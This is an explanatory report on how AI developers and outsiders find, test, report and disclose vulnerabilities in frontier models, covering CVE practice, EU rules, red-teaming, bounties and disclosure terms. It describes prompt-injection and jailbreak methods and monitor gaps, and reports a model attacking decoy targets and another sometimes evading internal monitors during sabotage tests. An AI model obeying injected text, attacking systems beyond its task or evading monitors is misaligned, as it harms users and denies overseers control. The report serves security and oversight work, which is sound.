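# How AI developers find, fix and document security vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems

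## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to cause an effect the system's maker meant to prevent. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, face vulnerabilities in the models, in the products that they or their customers build on the models, and in the computers that store and run them. Much of the work of dealing with these is ordinary computer security, which has decades of established practice, but the rest is newer. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from billions of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts using huge amounts of text. Nobody writes that behaviour as rules, so when the model does something its developer meant to prevent, there may be no faulty rule to correct.

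### How ordinary software vulnerabilities are handled

People who work on ordinary software find a weakness, report it, rank its severity, fix it and publish a description. For example, a researcher might notice that a file-sharing program, which thousands of companies run on their own servers, lets strangers read private files by editing a web address. The researcher privately sends the maker instructions for repeating the trick. The maker's staff repeat it, assess how much harm it could do, often with a numerical severity score, and decide how soon to act. Engineers add the missing check on who is asking for the file and release a new version. The maker and researcher then publish a description so that every company still running the old version knows to replace it.

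The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability tells the maker first, allows an agreed time for repairs, and only then makes it public. This avoids helping attackers before the vulnerability is fixed, but still informs customers and puts pressure on the maker to act. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the practice's thirty-year history and notes that following it also shows the finder's good faith and helps avoid legal involvement. Coordinated disclosure is increasingly compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a disclosure process.

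The published description usually carries a CVE identifier. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue started in 1999 and managed by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit. An identifier such as CVE-2023-29374 consists of a year and a serial number. It serves only to confirm that people are discussing the same weakness and does not indicate how serious the weakness is. MITRE lets other organisations issue identifiers within their own field and settles disputes. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, issues them for its own open-source projects. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database adds a standard name for the affected product, a category for the underlying mistake and a severity score. A hospital's IT staff can use the standard product names to compare the catalogue with a list of what they have installed and quickly see where they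 are exposed.

### Three kinds of weakness in AI

A model runs on a lot of conventional software, including libraries that do the arithmetic, servers that take in requests and databases that store conversations. Suppose a bug in one of those servers lets an outsider read other people's chats. The five steps apply without adjustment because the flaw is in conventional software and the AI is incidental. Whoever maintains the faulty code corrects it, the developer installs the correction on its machines, and the attack, which used to work every time, no longer works at all. Cattell and colleagues list CVE entries for bugs of this kind in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three free code libraries that many developers use to build and run models.

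Prompt injection is a less clear-cut case. Suppose a company sells an email agent, a model that can take actions such as reading a user's inbox and drafting and sending replies. A stranger sends the user a message with hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the stranger's message and forwards the invoices. The weakness exists because the model receives the user's request and the email's contents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts carry the user's authority.

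The company that built the email product can limit the damage from this attack, for example by having the agent ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. The model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, which makes the attack succeed less often but does not prevent it entirely. These may well be different companies, and each has some reason to consider the problem the other's responsibility.

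A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks get a single answer after much rewording, but the more serious ones work across many requests. For example, a user might find a passage of text that gets an answer when placed around almost any forbidden question. A chatbot that refuses a list of questions about dangerous pathogens when asked plainly will then answer most of them. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who needs only an ordinary account, whereas in prompt injection a third party attacks the user. Only the developer, or someone else with a copy of the weights, can retrain the model to refuse. Whoever runs the model for the public can also add a filter, usually a second, smaller model that screens requests and answers. A company that rents access to the model can add a filter to its own product.

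### Why jailbreaks strain the process

Flaws in AI models are harder to fix than conventional software bugs. An engineer can fix the file-sharing bug by adding the missing check, but an engineer investigating a jailbreak finds billions of weights, none of which is wrong on its own. Cattell and colleagues observe that fixing a problem in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that such models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. These remedies are all slower and less precise than a patch, and retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the reported problem.

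Whether a jailbreak works is also a matter of probability, because most language models choose their words partly at random. The same jailbreak may fail once and work a minute later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time therefore gives an attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the developer retrains the model and cuts the rate to 0.2%, that chance falls to 18%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has an 86% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not fully independent, and a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse similar ones. Since a fix may lower the success rate without bringing it to zero, someone has to decide what rate is low enough for the vulnerability to count as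 fixed. The right choice depends on how bad one success would be.

The same difficulty affects what counts as a valid report. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some spam. A complaint about one missed message is nearly useless to the vendor, and even thousands of them may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. By that standard, a jailbreak that works across many requests plainly deserves the full process, while a single odd answer usually does not. But Cattell and colleagues also accept that some outputs are unacceptable even once, and they offer no general rule for incidents between those extremes, so these have to be judged case by case.

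Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because developers run most commercial models on their own servers and can change them without telling anyone. Users often cannot tell which version produced an answer. Once the developer has acted on a problem, the person who found it can no longer reproduce it, so it is hard to show that the weakness was real or that the repair holds. Cattell and colleagues report that CVE identifiers for online services of this kind are rare.

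An input that defeats one company's model may also defeat others, because companies train their models by similar methods on overlapping text. Whoever finds such an input therefore has to decide which developers to tell. Conventional software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty library, but the library's maintainers can write one fix for everyone to install. Rival models share no such component, so each developer has to find its own fix at its own pace. If the finder publishes when the first developer is ready, attackers can use the description against the models that are still vulnerable.

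None of these difficulties is entirely new. Some conventional bugs appear only when two events happen at the same time, and engineers have long had to run repeated trials to find them. But engineers could count on those bugs having a cause that they could remove once they found it.

The last difficulty is that the CVE programme counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it harms the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component, meaning that a secret leaks, someone tampers with data or functions, or the component stops working. A chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen does not clearly fit this definition, because it has leaked no customer's secrets and still works. As a result, weaknesses in models have been treated inconsistently. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE entries that MITRE recognised as concerning machine learning, though the number will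 have grown since. In one, an exploit of a language model let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, which the definition plainly covers. The other, in a product of the security company Proofpoint, was harder to classify because exploiting it meant building an imitation of the company's model from many examples and their scores. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in a malware detector from Cylance, CERT, a body that coordinates responses to security problems, issued a public notice, but no CVE entry was created.

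They propose a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. This covers jailbreaks, but also a hiring model's bias against some group, which does harm without anyone exploiting it. The term also relies on developers to state the intent and scope clearly enough for others to hold them to it. A definition between the two suits security work better. It still requires that someone can use the weakness, but not that the harm fall on a computer. This is the sense of "vulnerability" given at the start, and it covers all three kinds.

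### The legal minimum in the EU

For the most capable models, the EU's AI Act regulates risks rather than defining vulnerabilities, and it leaves developers to work out which weaknesses contribute to those risks. These rules cover general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge explains.

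It is uncertain how many companies the threshold covers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers (the Act's word for companies that put a model on the market) would be subject to them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from mid-2025. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it. The Commission can do so, but the threshold in the July 2026 text is still 10^25.

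Providers of these models have four duties under Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full:

- (a) to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to document those tests;
- (b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
- (c) to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
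- (d) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of the four duties contains the word "vulnerability", but all three kinds of weakness fit somewhere among them. A hole in the servers that hold the weights falls under (d). The testing in (a) should find jailbreaks and the mitigation in (b) should reduce them, provided the harm they make possible is large enough to be systemic. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear is left to the developer. Prompt injection fits less well, because the duties apply to the model while much of the weakness lies in the product around it. The safety rules also apply to models and not to whole AI systems, but a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy says that providers should take account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, of the other software a model may be built into.

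The four short clauses of Article 55 leave much open, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice to supply the detail. It was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter ("the Code" from here on) concerns Article 55. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the benefit of signing is that the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the signatory keeps to the Code. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

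Adhering to the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but does not guarantee that regulators will find it compliant. The Code's stated objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, went further and described the Code as bringing a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as compliance. However, Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to European harmonised standards, and lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard exists.

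Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and must satisfy the Act's copyright and transparency rules in some other way. Not all 21 companies have Article 55 duties, since several are small firms, and the safety chapter is optional for providers with no systemic-risk model.

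Notably, Meta has not signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal in July 2025, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta did sign an EU code in July 2026, but that was a separate one on AI-generated content (PPC Land, 2026, *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the AI Code of Practice either. Not signing does not exempt a provider from Article 55, which the AI Office has had the power to enforce since August 2026. The Office sent its first requests for information that month. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it expected providers either to have signed or to be complying with the code's chapters another way, and it asked those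 with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

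## How developers look for weaknesses

Developers start looking for weaknesses before a model is finished and continue for as long as people use it. Staff first decide which harms to look for. They and hired specialists then attack the model by hand, and developers also use other models to attack it in bulk. Government institutes may test it as well. After release, developers monitor how people use the model. All of these steps can miss a weakness that nobody thought of at the start.

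### Deciding what to look for

Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a model, what they would want from it and where they would get stuck without it. Developers draw on experts in fields such as virology and network intrusion to produce scenarios that testers can act out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested and protected the model, mentions three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. OpenAI's cyber scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The company also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to prepare for more capable models.

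The scenarios also affect which findings matter. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer on biology because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Its testers therefore concentrate on jailbreaks that work repeatedly. This focus is sensible, but it depends on an assumption that OpenAI presents as a hypothesis. If the assumption is wrong for some weapon, the testers have been looking for the wrong kind of jailbreak.

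*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature. A model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what software surrounds it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Developers create some tests only in response to incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted two decoy targets in the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, without its production safeguards. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that two decoys provide limited evidence about other situations.

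### Attacks by people

In red-teaming, staff or hired specialists act as attackers. They start with a set of forbidden tasks and often have more access than a customer would. They give the developer transcripts of what they tried, so that it can repeat any attack that worked.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had given only help that its policy allows.

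In four of those sessions, however, the testers produced a working attack after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but this is not a measured result. The campaign found four flaws if one counts requests that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, and none otherwise. OpenAI's threat model for Astra explicitly includes such requests.

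Astra's test results also depended on what counted as a finding. Four private firms tested its safeguards through an interface that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards but leaves the model too impaired to be useful would score poorly.

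### Attacks by machines

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers also use one model to attack another. The attacking model needs examples or instructions, a lot of computing power and an automatic way to tell whether it has succeeded. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against Astra, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new ones. It estimates that one part of this work took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years, excluding the computing used by the attacking models.

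The old jailbreaks and their variations all failed on the benchmark that OpenAI used. OpenAI's own red-teamers also searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. The four outside firms had found nothing that qualified, perhaps partly because OpenAI's red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which OpenAI's external interfaces do not expose.

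Developers also use automated attacks to improve their defences. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI extended GPT-5.6's filters to cover universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming, and added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI focused on training the model itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

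These comparisons are biased in Astra's favour, because the attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised one attacker's patterns.

Anthropic's automated attacker can call the target model up to 400 times per task and receives feedback on which attempts the safeguards blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones. Anthropic later changed some of the tasks, reran the test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

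Automated testing works best where a program can check the result, such as whether the attacker in a hacking exercise obtained the secret file. A program can't check advice about a pathogen in the same way, so developers rely on other models or on experts to judge the answers. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17.1% may include both useless answers and dangerous ones. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers a model does give vary a lot in risk.

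### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both bring national security expertise that companies may lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what such testing can find.

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse websites for its user. It found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that tested only the software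 or only the model could easily have dismissed the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute tested the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. The teams met roughly once a week.

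This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed product code, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. It also closed configuration gaps that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. OpenAI separately reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns on its biological safeguards.

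Safeguards have improved across the industry, but the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. It also reports that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026 the institute's red team still needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

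These figures apply only to the subjects tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Companies had invested heavily in safeguards against the biological requests. A system card that covers only those requests can make a model look far more robust than it is.

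### Why a clean test proves little

Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026). An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found none either, SecurityWeek reported. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The earlier tests could not settle the dispute, because failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

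The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and testers make 500 independent tries. Each try fails with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 500 fail is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

The testers would miss the flaw about 61% of the time. They would need roughly 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If users then made a million such attempts after release, about 1,000 would succeed.

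After 500 failed attempts in a row, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.6%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. The firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts on Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. By the same calculation, this would rule out success rates above about 1 in 2,200 with the same confidence.

But that holds only if the prompts were typical of what real attackers will send and independent of each other. Rewordings of one idea are not independent. Skilled testers also learn from each refusal and can find a flaw much sooner than blind repetition would. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to how thorough a test was, unless the developer also describes who made them and how much they varied.

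Developers can at least report what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. The security firm Gray Swan used an apparently harder measure, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, on 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated this chance at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but Gray Swan's measure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

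### Watching how people use the model

Far more people use a model after release than in any test. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or hacking, and a second model to judge whether to block the answer. If an account repeatedly raises concern, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban it. The company also turns difficult real conversations into new tests.

OpenAI runs a separate monitor for harmful actions that the user never requested, such as deleting data. It reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause a conversation. It has several gaps:

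- It does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.
- Some requests through another interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot connect them or pause the conversation automatically.
- It works alongside the model instead of approving each action first, so harm can happen before it steps in.

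In adversarial tests, Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Developers that publish a model's weights cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

### What the Code requires

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to much of this work. The Code contains both measures that signatories have promised to carry out, called "binding" here, and examples that they may replace.

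| Part of the Code | Binding on signatories | Example only |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.3: tests of safeguards | Test whether safety mitigations work, including under adversarial pressure, using at least state-of-the-art techniques | Jailbreaks, and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove its safeguards) |
| Appendix 3.4: testers' resources | Give qualified teams adequate access, information, time, computing power and staff | At least 20 business days, as a suitable period for most evaluations |
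| Appendix 3.5: outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, unless an exception applies | A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days |
| Measure 3.5: monitoring after release | Carry out appropriate monitoring, including in the signatory's own products, and take the listed methods into account | The 11 methods on the list |

How deeply signatories must test a safeguard under Appendix 3.3 depends on how much they rely on it. If a model could help with a biological weapon and only a filter prevents this, the filter needs much more testing than one that blocks a minor harm. Signatories must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguard and how likely it is to weaken in future. Access under Appendix 3.4 includes, where appropriate, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

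Appendix 3.5 lets a signatory go without outside evaluation for a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Broadly, this means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and that the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The second is when the signatory searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory judges how much weight to give that uncertainty, so a shortage of evaluators could weaken the safeguard considerably.

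These appendices govern the full risk assessment, which signatories carry out before release and again after certain changes. Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing or when more users gain access. The lighter tests do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

Measure 3.5 lists 11 monitoring methods that a signatory must consider, though it need not adopt any particular one. Several gather outside reports through user feedback, anonymous channels, incident forms and bug bounties. Others involve community-run evaluations, regular discussions with affected people and support for independent research. The rest rely on observation: following public forums and known malware, logging use in ways that protect privacy, collecting information on breaches of the model's terms, and monitoring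 things outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning.

Measure 3.5 sets firmer requirements for access. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The same "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and may not train on the test results without the evaluators' permission. The measure also restricts retaliation against these evaluators. A separate appendix covers tests of the developer's networks and premises.

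## How outsiders report weaknesses

Many people who find weaknesses in AI systems have no contract with the developer and no invitation to test. In 2026, researchers at a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI using Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Outsiders like these need a channel that accepts their report and staff who will act on it, and they usually want to publish what they found. The large developers offer most of this for conventional software flaws but much less for jailbreaks, including the most dangerous ones.

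### Which reports the developers accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. The longest-running ones cover conventional flaws. Google has had a bounty for its web services since November 2010. OpenAI's security bounty, which started in April 2023, had paid for reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now normally earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses.

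These programmes generally exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic limits its public security bounty to infrastructure and code, and asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule slightly differently, reporting that Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. On either account, getting a Google model to explain how to make a weapon does not qualify for a reward.

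In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public programme for harms that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injection there if the attack hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The threshold saves staff from investigating attacks they cannot reproduce, but it excludes some that would be useful to a criminal. If an injection that works 30% of the time is sent to ten people's agents, it has about a 97% chance of hijacking at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. The attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would only just have qualified.

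Jailbreaks are outside this programme too, though OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate bounties for jailbreaks that unlock biological information, and researchers must apply to join. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) has since made this bounty permanent and doubled the top reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with the live safeguards.

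Anthropic also has two channels that anyone can use. One is a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, available in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. The other is for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and Anthropic launched it after Claude Fable 5 returned to service in the summer of 2026. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the second channel's terms.

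| Channel | Accepts | Top reward | Entry and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open to anyone |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injection and other harmful actions by agents | Paid | Open to anyone |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Conventional flaws | Paid | Open; publication needs Anthropic's written confirmation |
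| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic biology form | Universal jailbreaks | None stated | Open; no secrecy terms stated |
| Anthropic hacking channel | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open; no non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic coordinates timing |
| Google AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws | $20,000 | Open to anyone |

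### What a report contains and who checks it

A developer can act on a report only if its staff can repeat the attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) therefore asks for the vulnerability's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, and evidence such as scripts or screenshots. Researchers should also describe the possible impact, suggest a fix and mention any plans to publish. The policy allows one vulnerability per report. In its bounty, Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report of a problem and may close false or merely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI models.

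Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports about models also need to state the exact model and version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website or programming interface, or through other companies' products. A jailbreak that works on one of these may fail on another because the safeguards differ. Most forms, however, ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest.

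Longer forms can discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7 in OpenAI's bounty to 53 at MITRE. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and only one of those three, Anthropic's, belonged to a developer.

The developer's own staff check the report. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort incoming reports and can pass them to each other, so a researcher who submits to the wrong programme should not lose much. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, then decides at its sole discretion whether a vulnerability exists. For biological jailbreaks, it pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to rate how detailed and accurate the elicited answers are.

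This leaves the developer judging a report that may embarrass it. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They write that even with FAR.AI's standing and contacts, developers dispute how serious its findings are and do not guarantee to act on any of them. FAR.AI would benefit from more outside testing, but its experience is still informative, because developers are unlikely to take a stranger's report more seriously.

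The dispute over Fable 5 shows how widely judgements of a reported weakness can differ. In June 2026, an outside report of a narrow hacking jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch. Anthropic examined the report and found that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues' 2024 proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure included an independent panel to settle disagreements between reporters and developers, but no such panel was available for Fable 5.

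### What researchers may publish

A researcher who reports a conventional flaw can usually publish eventually, but the company has a lot of control over when. Anthropic's security bounty runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report by default becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects. Individual programmes can add conditions, and Anthropic forbids researchers from revealing even that a vulnerability exists until it confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic describes this as coordinating the timing and supports researchers' right to publish, but it sets no deadline for confirming.

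Anthropic applies a stricter timetable to other companies. When it finds flaws in their software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most severe flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, unless it sees a compelling security reason not to. OpenAI sets no fixed timetable for flaws it finds elsewhere, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) reserves the right to publish without the vendor's consent, for example if the vendor does not respond or is slow to act. Neither company gives outsiders a comparable right to publish when it is slow to act itself.

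The terms for biological jailbreaks are much stricter. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak they found without express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

Testing someone else's computer systems can break the law or a company's terms of use, so many companies publish a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic promises this to anyone who it alone judges has made a good-faith effort to follow its security policies. Researchers must avoid causing harm, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and not demand payment for disclosing it. Both policies that contain the promise exclude jailbreaks, although Anthropic invites people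 to report jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to extract forbidden answers also breaches developers' usage policies. A researcher who does this cannot be sure that the promise applies.

### The argument over dangerous jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers outside private bounty programs have no safe way to report a jailbreak that unlocks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Joining a bounty program may permanently prevent them from discussing their finding, and posting it online helps attackers, so their remaining option is to write to a general address and hope for a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

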